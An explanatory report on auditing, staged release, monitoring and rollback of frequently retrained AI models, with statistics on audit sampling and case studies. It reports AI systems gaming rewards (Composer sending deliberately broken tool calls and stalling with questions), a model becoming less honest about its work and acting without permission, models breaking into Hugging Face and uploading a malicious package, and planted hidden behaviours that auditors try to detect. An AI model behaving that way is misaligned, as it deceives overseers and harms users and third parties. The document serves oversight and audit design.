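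Live traffic supplies many fresh questions about ordinary use, but few about dangerous capabilities. Experts usually have to write those, and replacing them every five hours would be too expensive. Developers should save their most expensive questions for the few versions that experts examine closely, rather than use them in the routine gate.

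## Choosing which models get a deep audit

A deep audit is an expert-led examination of a single version, and it can take days or weeks. A developer that releases 134 versions in four weeks can audit only a few this way, so it has to choose which ones. If it chooses at random, it can use the results to draw conclusions about the whole set of versions and the training process that made them, but not to clear any individual version that wasn't audited.

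### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a share *p* of versions has a serious fault, and an audit of a faulty version always finds it. The chance that *n* independent random audits find at least one faulty version is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a fault rate of 5%, reaching a 95% chance takes 59 audits. At 1%, it takes 299.

The chance of finding a faulty model is slightly higher in a finite set, because auditors never draw the same model twice. If 10 of 500 variants are faulty and auditors examine 50, the chance of missing all ten is 450/500 × 449/499 × … × 441/491, or about 35%. They would find at least one about 65% of the time, and would need 129 audits to reach 95%. The number of audits matters far more than the share of models they cover. With the same fault rate among 5,000 variants, 50 audits would find at least one faulty model 64% of the time.

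Even if auditors find no faults in a sample of versions, other versions may have them. For example, if auditors examined 59 of 134 versions and found no faults, they could rule out six or more faulty versions with 95% confidence, but up to five of the 75 unaudited versions could still be faulty.

It therefore takes few random audits to detect a widespread problem and many to detect a rare one. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the same formula to audits of whether researchers understand the AI-written work they approve. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues advise choosing some of the projects to audit based on signs of risk.

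### Auditors miss faults too

Real audits often miss faults. If an audit of a faulty version finds the fault with probability *s*, the chance of finding at least one fault becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured *s* for an AI auditor. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the target to continue, this rose to 58.0%.

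| Chance of finding the fault in a faulty version | Audits needed at a 5% fault rate | Audits needed at a 1% fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
| 58.0% | 102 | 516 |
| 35.5% | 168 | 843 |

The detection rates behind these averages vary widely by fault. Using conversation alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. In one set of models, it found hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without a tool that reads the model's internal activity, and in 14 with it. Repeating an audit that rarely detects a fault achieves little, so a second audit of the same version should use different tools.

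Human experts may do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Every model in AuditBench had a fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) included harmless fine-tunes as well as malicious ones, so its design can measure both false alarms and missed malicious models. An AI auditor examined each fine-tuned model 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

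### Four ways to select models

| Method | Who gets audited | Good for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every version has the same chance | Estimating the fault rate, and finding faults nobody expected | Rare faults |
| Risk-weighted | Mostly versions with doubtful test results, sensitive training data or large changes | Finding as many faults as possible | Faults that look low-risk |
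| Usage-weighted | Mostly versions with the most traffic | Estimating how many users encounter a fault | Internal checkpoints and small specialist models |
| Lineage-based | Mostly parents of many models | Faults that many versions share | Faults that arise in the descendants |

Weighting models by usage makes sense for everyday faults such as flattery, since the harm grows with the number of conversations. But it is a poor guide to catastrophic risks, because a company's most capable model may have only a few hundred users, all of them employees.

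Choosing models by lineage can let one audit cover many models. *Safety Direction Adapter* includes a January 2026 count of Hugging Face models derived from popular small models. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B had 608 fine-tunes, 173 adapters (small sets of added weights), 14 merges and 235 compressed copies. A fault in that parent could affect these 1,030 models. A clean audit of the parent is much less informative about the derived models, because fine-tuning can damage safeguards that worked in the original.

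Lineage also affects when to audit. The formula for random draws assumes that faults occur independently, but a fault often persists when a developer trains each version from the last. If the developer audits one version a week, a persistent fault will be in an audited version within a week of appearing. A fault in only one of a month's 134 versions has a 3% chance of being in one of the four audited.

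Auditing whichever models are easiest to reach is a fifth method, and a bad one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models, chosen partly because their developers had published enough data, and acknowledges that such a sample can't support firm statistical conclusions. A developer that audits only its best-documented versions would have the same problem, and may well miss its worst versions because they are poorly documented.

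### Why some draws should stay random

Tax authorities have faced the same choice for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 tax returns a year at random and selects others by estimated risk. The random audits are unpopular because they burden honest taxpayers, but the IRS uses them to estimate total underpayment, find new kinds of evasion and train its risk score.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) compared methods for choosing which tax returns to audit, using the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

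| How returns were chosen | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found almost nothing | Bias in estimated underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% |
| Highest predicted, plus some at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| By lottery, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% |

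Choosing only the riskiest returns found the most money but gave a badly biased picture of taxpayers as a whole. The lottery found nearly as much and avoided the bias, because every return had a known chance of selection and the researchers could correct for those chances.

The correction divides each faulty version found by its probability of being audited. Suppose a developer has 20 high-risk versions and 100 ordinary ones, and gives each high-risk version a 25% chance of an audit and each ordinary version a 5% chance. It can expect about ten audits. If the audits find three faulty high-risk versions and no faulty ordinary ones, the raw fault rate is about 30%. The corrected estimate is 3/0.25, or 12 faulty versions out of 120, which is 10%.

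Small samples make this estimate unstable. One faulty ordinary version would count as 20 versions (1/0.05) and raise the estimate from 10% to 27%. In the tax simulations too, the lottery's estimates varied about twice as much as those from a fully random sample.

AI developers have more reason than the IRS to choose some audits at random, because they have no long record of past audits to build a good risk score from. But they can do only a few random deep audits. A developer that does four deep audits a month and chooses one of them at random gets 12 random audits a year. If 5% of versions are faulty, those 12 audits have only a 46% chance of including a faulty one. It would be better to estimate the fault rate by running long automated audits on a larger random sample, and reserve most of the experts' time for risky versions. The random expert audits would still be worth doing, because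 they could find faults that both the risk score and the automated auditor miss.

### Sampling what the process selects

A random sample can also mislead if it comes from the wrong set of models. When a developer releases the best-scoring of several candidates, faults that raise scores, such as a tendency to cheat on tests, will be more common among released models than among all candidates.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied this problem in engineering and scientific searches, where a fast predictive model scores many candidates and researchers adopt the one with the highest score. If the predictive model badly overrates 1% of candidates, a random sample would usually contain few of them. But overrated candidates tend to have high scores, so the chance that the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is overrated can be as high as 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>,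 or 63%.

The increase doesn't always happen, and random sampling doesn't reveal when it will. In one experiment, Ma and Zhao trained two predictive models with the same recipe. Random checks found that they overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. When each model picked its top-rated candidate from 1,000, the model with the 24.7% rate never picked an overrated one, while the other always did.

One solution is to repeat the whole selection process many times and check only the winners. About 300 checks without a failure are enough to establish that no more than 1% of winners are bad. If each winner is the best of 100 candidates, getting the same guarantee from random checks on candidates would require showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 candidates are bad, which takes about 30,000 checks without a failure.

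The result of such an audit no longer holds once someone retrains the predictive model. Ma and Zhao also repeated their audits after changing the goal of the search. A new audit of 120 checks gave a valid guarantee in all 24 cases, so renewal took no more checks than the original audit.

In these experiments, researchers chose settings and designs for neural networks and other models, and they knew the right answer for every candidate. Safety auditors don't, and nobody can do 300 deep audits to check one release process. The lesson for AI developers is to draw audit samples from versions that passed the release gate, because those versions include whatever the gate tends to overrate and are the ones people use.

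### Schedules that a company can game

A company that knows when auditors will look can behave well on that day. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated this over 12 reporting rounds in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. In each round, a company reports a figure, such as the share of its decisions that were correct. In some rounds, an auditor compares the reported figure with the true one and raises an alarm if the gap is too large to be sampling error.

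They tested a single audit, an audit every third round, and four audits in randomly chosen rounds. The company knew all the dates in advance. The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor detected each tactic.

| The company's tactic | Single audit | Every third round | Four random rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add five points to every report | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Report the best of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
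| Report figures two rounds late | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Add five points, but only between audits | Never | Never | Never |
| Add five points, and base the report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 | Never | Never | Never |

Choosing dates at random didn't help against a company that knew them. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates secret, the auditor took 1.3 rounds on average to catch a company that exaggerated constantly, and 2.1 to catch one that guessed the dates and behaved honestly on those. It caught both in all 30 simulations.

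Secrecy doesn't help when a company hides a gap by reporting few cases. The auditor could detect a gap of about 3 points with 1,000 cases, but only a gap of nearly 10 points or more with 100. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the tactic at the first audit, two rounds in. The rule would also flag an honest company that had few cases to report, so auditors need a way to tell the two apart.

Another policy was to audit every remaining round once a gap of more than four points appeared. When a company exaggerated constantly, this policy halved unaudited false reporting compared with an audit every third round. It failed when a company reported honestly in the rounds scheduled for audit, because the auditor never saw a first gap.

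The simulations are simple and the researchers chose the tactics, so the results don't show how often real companies use them. But a developer that updates its model every five hours could easily deploy a more cautious version for an audit and replace it the same day.

Outside auditors can prevent that by drawing from a register of versions that have already been in service and keeping the choice secret until they request the weights. Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for their audits of researchers. The auditors prepare without telling the team, then schedule the meeting too soon for anyone to cram. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, releases that depend on the work have to wait.

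### Letting findings guide the audit

After choosing a version, auditors must decide what to examine in it. Following up whatever looks suspicious is efficient, but the share of failures among cases chosen this way doesn't show how often the model fails in general.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* describes a method for drawing valid conclusions from this kind of search. It tests two claims at once:

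- **The model's claim:** performance meets a target in every group of inputs above a certain size, such as 5% of the total.
- **The auditor's claim:** the auditor's search will find a group that falls short within a set number of cases.

To test a model's claimed accuracy, the auditor bets against it on each case, using a continually valid test like the one described earlier. If the target is 83% and the auditor suspects that accuracy is only 58% in some group, each failure in that group multiplies the auditor's stake by 0.42/0.17, or about 2.5, and each success multiplies it by 0.58/0.83, or about 0.7. If the auditor is right, the stake will typically grow twentyfold after about 17 cases, which is enough to reject the claimed accuracy at the 5% level.

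Simulations gave similar results. An auditor that already knew the fault's location needed 15 to 25 cases. One that had to learn where to look usually needed more, but still did much better than auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan.

The method also worked on a medical system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor had no information about the categories, but it still learned to concentrate on cases from categories with low agreement.

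A system takes longer to pass an audit than to fail one. The method can't validly reject the auditor's claim until the auditor has tried all the planned cases, because a good search might still succeed later. A pass is also less informative when the search is less thorough. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had real faults. Those passes correctly described the particular audits, but could easily be mistaken for evidence that the systems were sound.

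A report on a deep audit should describe how the auditors searched and how often the same approach finds planted faults. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model passed because it is good or because the audit was weak.

### What auditors of online platforms do

Europe's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to pay for independent audits every year, and these audits offer early evidence of how professional auditors choose samples. The rules define "detection risk" as the risk that an auditor misses a misstatement that matters for compliance. Auditors must choose samples to minimise that risk, and must justify their sample size and sampling method.

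Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, compared the first risk assessments and audits. They found that practice varied widely and that many reports gave too little detail for readers to evaluate the samples:

- EY typically tested 25 items from any population above 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception.
- KPMG mostly sampled at random and took larger samples where it saw more risk.
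- Deloitte combined statistical methods with its auditors' judgement, but didn't name the mathematical models it used to set sample sizes.
- Holistic AI, which audited Wikimedia, used non-statistical methods.

A sample of 25 is small for finding rare problems. It has a 72% chance of including at least one error if 5% of items are wrong, but only a 22% chance if 1% are. Even if all 25 items are correct, the true error rate could still be 11%. A sample this size may be enough to check whether a routine control works at all, which is what EY's method is for, but it would be far too small to establish that dangerous models are rare.

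Snapchat's own risk assessment was the clearest. The company took random samples every day and reported a 95% confidence level with a margin of error of five percentage points, which requires at most about 385 items. AI developers could easily adopt that standard of reporting. An audit report should give the number of versions in service, how auditors chose the sample, which versions they excluded, and the smallest fault rate they could reliably detect.

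### Auditing models after they retire

Auditors can still spend four weeks on a model that leaves service after five hours, if the developer keeps it. Retrospective audits don't delay a release, and the weights can't change during the work. If auditors choose from a complete archive afterwards, the company also can't tailor a version to the audit. Better tools may find faults that nobody could have detected at the time. The drawback is that any harm to users has already happened.

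Evidence disappears quickly without an archive. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on social media posts in which about 2% of the data became unavailable each month for the first 18 months, or roughly 30% in total. If a developer overwrites a model's weights without keeping a copy, nobody can test that version again.

Incomplete records also make old results hard to use. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested several commercial models under their public names but didn't record which snapshot answered or when. The paper acknowledges that its results apply only to the versions in service during the study. A loading error also left four prompts out of the results for 22 models. The paper's detailed files revealed these gaps, which someone might otherwise have counted as refusals.

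A useful archive would contain:

| Item | Why auditors need it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and their fingerprint | To test the same model again | As long as any descendant is in use, and at least until the next full assessment |
| System prompts, tools and filters | To recreate what users had access to | As long as the weights |
| Settings and serving software | To reproduce its answers | As long as the weights |
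| Test questions, answers, scores and judge versions | To distinguish a faulty model from a faulty test | Ten years, like the evaluation records that the Code requires |
| Samples of real conversations | To find out whether a fault affected anyone | Months, unless an investigation needs them, because they contain private information |
| Lineage record | To find the model's descendants | Ten years |

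The periods are suggestions, except for the Code's ten-year rule. A large developer can afford the storage. If each version takes up one terabyte and storage costs $5 per terabyte each month, keeping all 1,752 versions from a year of five-hourly releases would cost $8,760 a month. Security is a bigger concern, since a thief could misuse a retired model as easily as a current one.

A developer that can't keep every model version should save its reference models, every version involved in an incident, and every version with descendants in use. It should also save a random sample of the rest, and someone independent should draw that sample before the developer deletes anything. Otherwise, the developer could delete its most embarrassing versions, and the ones left for auditors would look misleadingly good.

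Suppose an audit finds that version 60 secretly favours the developer's own products, and version 134 is now in service. The developer doesn't need to repeat the whole audit on each of the 74 versions since. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is much easier to check a suspicion than to come up with the right one. The developer can therefore do the following:

1. Turn the finding into a short test, and confirm that version 60 fails it and a known good version passes.
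2. Run the test on version 134 and on every other descendant still in use, including customers' fine-tunes where possible.
3. Restrict or replace the versions that fail. Bodkin and colleagues would likewise pause every release that depends on work that failed an audit.
4. Find where the fault began. If version 1 was sound and the fault persisted once it appeared, test version 30, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests are enough to find the first faulty version among the 59 candidates.
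5. Check other models that used the same training data or method, even if they descend from a different parent.
6. Add the test to the light test suite.

A pass on the short test is good evidence only if the test still works on later versions, which may express the same fault differently. Experts should therefore also directly examine at least one later version that is still in use. If the fault disappeared before version 134, the developer should find out which change removed it, because a later round of training could bring it back.

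## Releasing in stages, monitoring and rolling back

Some faulty versions will pass every test and reach users before an expert audit finds their faults. The harm they do depends on how many people use them and how quickly the developer notices the fault and withdraws the version. Companies that run large websites have dealt with this problem for years, because they change their software constantly and some of the changes break it. AI developers can borrow most of their methods, but a few kinds of harm from AI have no good equivalent in ordinary software.

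### How software companies release changes

Changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018). Google's engineers still prefer frequent small releases to occasional large ones because small changes are easier to undo and fixes reach users sooner, as Google's *Canarying Releases* explains. This argument applies only partly to AI. An engineer can read a small edit to a program, but even a short round of training can alter every weight in a model, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading the new weights.

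In a staged release, or canary, a company applies a change to a small part of its service for a limited time and compares the results with the rest, the control. Suppose a faulty release makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. If it receives only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1% instead of the 20% it would be in a full release. The lower rate is much better for users but harder to notice, so the company has to record failures separately for each version.

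Google advises choosing a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that clearly indicate trouble for users. Too many measures, or limits that are too strict, cause so many false alarms that engineers ignore the system or turn it off. The first stage should be small and used to catch obvious failures such as crashes. Later stages can be larger and include noisier measures. The old and new versions should run at the same time, because comparing Sunday's users with Monday's would mix the effect of the release with that of the working week.

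A chatbot developer should generally assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a version. Google warns that one version's response can change what a user sends next, and the other version may then receive that message. This matters more for a chatbot that remembers past conversations.

Companies also wait between stages. According to an Amazon article quoted in Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, a typical Amazon release waits at least one hour after each single-server stage and at least 12 hours after the first regional wave. Those two waits add up to at least 13 hours, more than twice as long as Cursor's fastest release cycle. Some stages also require a minimum number of requests, so that a release doesn't pass just because traffic was low. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists rapid follow-on releases without waiting time as a common mistake.

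### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who build a product want to release changes quickly, while those who keep it running want fewer changes. Google settles this disagreement with an error budget, which limits actual failures in service, unlike the statistical budget for wrongly accepting a version. As Google's *Embracing Risk* describes it, managers set a reliability target, and the budget is the gap between that target and perfect reliability. If the target is to answer 99.999% of queries successfully over a quarter, the budget is a failure rate of 0.001%. An incident that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail uses up a fifth of it. Releases can continue while some budget is left.

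Under Thurgood's example policy, a service that gets a million requests in a four-week window and aims for 99.9% success has a budget of 1,000 failures. If it exceeds that budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent faults until the service meets its target again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must hold a review and commit to at least one top-priority action to address the cause.

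An error budget is particularly useful for a model that changes several times a day, because it adds up the harm from all versions, including declines that were each too small to fail the release tests.

If engineers keep working during a release freeze, unreleased changes build up, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows when the freeze ends. Similarly, if an AI developer kept training through a freeze, the first version released afterwards would differ from its predecessor far more than usual, so it should get more testing than an ordinary update.

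Error budgets also don't suit every failure. Google gives the example of an app for managing contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the fault while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, it would be right to take the whole service down. For an AI product, a stop rule could look like this:

| What monitoring finds | Response |
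|---|---|
| One confirmed case of severe harm, such as useful help with a weapon | Withdraw the version at once, and suspend the service if older versions may share the fault |
| More suspicious conversations than in the control group | Stop widening access while people read them |
| A sudden change in ordinary behaviour | Stop widening access and look for the cause |
| Four-week budget exhausted | Halt all releases except urgent fixes |
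| Monitoring stops working | Stop widening access until it works again |

The developer should write these rules before the release. Afterwards, there will always be a commercial reason to wait for more evidence.

### How Cursor retrains Composer every five hours

Cursor's Composer is the clearest public example of continuously releasing new model weights. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to update all the weights. It then runs its tests, including CursorBench, and deploys the new checkpoint if there are no significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues report that the whole process takes about five hours. If "significant" means statistically significant, a small test would block very few bad versions.

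One reason for the speed is the training method, which works best with data from the model version it is about to update. Older data would make training harder, and the model would be more likely to take a rewarded behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the benefits for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. Composer's code edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error. All three measures are about usefulness and speed, so they probably wouldn't reveal that the model had started writing less secure code.

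Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately sending a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the behaviour.

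The second was its habit of putting off risky edits by asking questions, which was not penalized. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Versions with the habit had presumably already passed the release tests.

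Avoiding penalties by doing less was a fault in Composer, but a similar incentive produced the behavior Cursor wanted in Tab, an earlier product that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each step of releasing a version and collecting data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so Tab should stay silent unless the chance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%.

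Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier when a model trains on real use, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users will object because they are trying to get something done. Their objections alert developers to the problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. It also depends on users noticing the problem and disliking it, so flattery may go unreported because many people enjoy it.

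### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's overly flattering update to GPT-4o was an attempt to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each of the changes in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

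The new model did more than flatter people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the launch:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them mainly to track progress.
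- In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new model.
- Expert testers spent time talking to it, and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and hadn't asked the expert testers to look for it. It had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease. It chose to launch, and later called that the wrong decision.

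| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update went from its first users to all of them in about a day, which left little time to stop it partway. But a slower release with the same measurements might not have helped, because the A/B test was already a small first stage and its results favoured the update. To catch the fault, OpenAI needed to measure something other than whether people liked the answers.

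The company promised to formally treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

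### What OpenAI's later updates show

OpenAI has since announced some small updates. In February 2026 it publicised an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "not a huge change" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026).

The announcements haven't always been complete. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) for a May 28 update to GPT-5.5 Instant covers writing style, pacing and the removal of a feature called canvas. It doesn't mention sycophancy or explain the model's known limitations. Yet Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reported that an OpenAI research lead had posted that the update also reduced sycophancy and improved factual accuracy. If so, the release notes left out the changes that mattered most for safety. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, on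 the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, still described sycophancy as a problem that OpenAI was working to reduce.

There is stronger evidence that bad behaviour can now block a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pearl (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, wrote that the model had become less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Before the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI had used its tests of deception mainly to track progress. But Astra was a major release, so its cancellation is only weak evidence of how strictly the company treats minor updates.

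### How long monitoring takes to find a rare harm

Suppose a service handles a million conversations an hour and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to a new version. If the new version causes a certain harm in one conversation out of 10,000 and the old version never does, the expected number of harmful conversations is one an hour.

If a failure occurs once an hour on average, the chance of at least one case in *t* hours is 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>, which reaches 95% after three hours. The model handles 30,000 conversations in that time, as many as a test needs to rule out the same failure rate.

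Real monitors miss some cases. If the monitor catches a share *s* of them, the chance of detecting at least one within *t* hours falls to 1 − e<sup>−*st*</sup>, and reaching 95% takes about 3/*s* hours.

| Share of cases caught | Time for a 95% chance of catching one | Chance of catching one in five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 hours | 99% |
| 50% | 6 hours | 92% |
| 10% | 30 hours | 39% |
| 1% | 12.5 days | 5% |

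A monitor that catches one case in ten would therefore usually find nothing before Cursor replaced the version on its fastest cycle. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one case within five hours, the developer would have to send 6% of traffic to the new version instead of 1%.

A small first stage reduces the harm that occurs while the developer responds, but not the average number of people harmed before the first detection. That average is 1/*s* at any stage size, or ten if the monitor catches a tenth of cases. Ten cases take ten hours on average with 1% of traffic and six minutes with all of it. If a rollback then takes 24 hours, as OpenAI's did, another 24 people are harmed with 1% of traffic and another 2,400 with all of it. If the rollback takes an hour, the figures are 1 and 100.

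False alarms slow detection further. Suppose the monitor catches every real case but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, for both versions. It will then flag about 11 of the new version's conversations an hour, compared with about 10 if the version were fine. If the developer only counted flags, it would need about 64 hours for an 80% chance of seeing a difference at the 5% significance level. People who read the flagged conversations could find a real case much sooner. At ten minutes per conversation, each hour's flags would take 110 minutes to read, so two reviewers could keep up.

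At these rates, a bad version can quickly use up an error budget. Suppose the developer allows one case of this harm per million conversations, or 672 cases over four weeks. With all the traffic, the faulty version would use 20% of that budget, the level that requires a review, in about 80 minutes and all of it in less than seven hours. With 1% of the traffic for three hours, it would use less than half a percent of the budget.

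### Fitting the stages into a fast cycle

A three-hour stage at 1% leaves only two hours of a five-hour cycle for all later stages combined. Google strongly advises against running several trials at once, because they can contaminate each other's results and make an emergency harder to understand.

A developer could instead train a version every five hours but release only one a day to all its users, keeping the others to a small group. This would slow down a product like Composer, because each cycle needs billions of tokens from the latest version. A group of 1% of users would take a hundred times as long to produce them, and a group of 20% would take five times as long. A company that trains on live use therefore can't combine very small release groups with very fast cycles unless it has far more users than it needs for training. It makes sense to reserve the fast cycle for changes with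 little potential for harm, such as changes to when an editor offers a suggestion.

### Rolling back a model

A rollback is quickest when the old version is still running. Some companies keep two copies of a service, one live and one on standby, and switch between them by redirecting traffic. This takes twice the computing resources, which is expensive for a large model. It costs less to keep the old version running for most users until the new one has passed its final stage, and to keep some spare capacity for a while afterwards. OpenAI's rollback took a day, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems across the service. It changed the system prompt first, which reduced the harm in the meantime.

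Rolling back to the previous version may not fix a fault. When each version trains from the last, a fault can grow gradually, as Composer's habit of asking questions would have done. The version released five hours earlier would have had almost the same habit. The developer needs to find the last version that behaved well, which requires having kept the weights and logs.

Restoring old weights also leaves the cause of the bad behaviour in place. If the reward still favours that behaviour, the next round of training will probably teach it again. Cursor dealt with both of Composer's tricks by changing how it scored them. The developer should also remove the faulty version's conversations from the training data, and check whether that version saved anything to users' stored memories that a later version would read.

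After a rollback, reviewers should find out why each earlier stage missed the fault. OpenAI's published review of the GPT-4o update is a good example, because it identified a missing test, an A/B test with the wrong measures and a decision to overrule the testers. Fixing only the faulty reward would have corrected the model but left the release process unchanged.

### Harm that a rollback can't undo

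Google's calculation of how much a canary reduces harm assumes that harm is proportional to the traffic exposed. This is reasonable for failed requests, but the chapter notes that it doesn't cover incidents such as a data leak. A model that gives someone working instructions for a weapon could do all the damage in one conversation, and withdrawing the model an hour later doesn't take back the instructions. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a similar case involving software, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python code. Deleting such a package wouldn't help anyone who had already installed it.

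To prevent irreversible harm, a developer has to block the action before it happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models. It also distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as isolating the model from other systems or having classifiers stop dangerous requests. A fast rollback is a reasonable main defence against rudeness or bad formatting, but if a model has helped someone with weapons, a rollback can only prevent further cases.

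Short trials miss harms that take longer to appear. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback on GPT-4o and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person might enjoy a flattering chatbot for weeks before relying on it for a bad decision. If a harm takes four weeks to appear, a user of a product on Cursor's fastest schedule may have used 134 versions by then, and nobody could tell which one caused it. A developer could keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on a fixed reference model for several months and compare them with everyone else. This would reveal harm from the whole series of updates, but not which update caused it. The reference model would still need urgent security fixes.

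A developer can't roll back weights that people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version and ask them to switch, but it can't delete their copies or the models they have made from them. If Moonshot found a serious fault in Kimi K2.5, Cursor would have to correct Composer, which it built from that model. A developer can still stage the release by offering the model through its own service before publishing the weights. But it will learn little from conversations on a filtered service about what people will do once they can remove the filters and retrain the model.

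### Harm before public release

AI agents can do harm during testing, a period software engineers usually treat as safe because a program on a test machine has no users to harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, before a staged public release could have limited the damage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote afterwards in a post that Axios quoted that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests.

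Stages and stop rules therefore need to begin inside the company. A new checkpoint could start with no internet access and only a few harmless tools, then get more access and tools as it passes tests. Automatic monitoring should be able to halt a test as well as a release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

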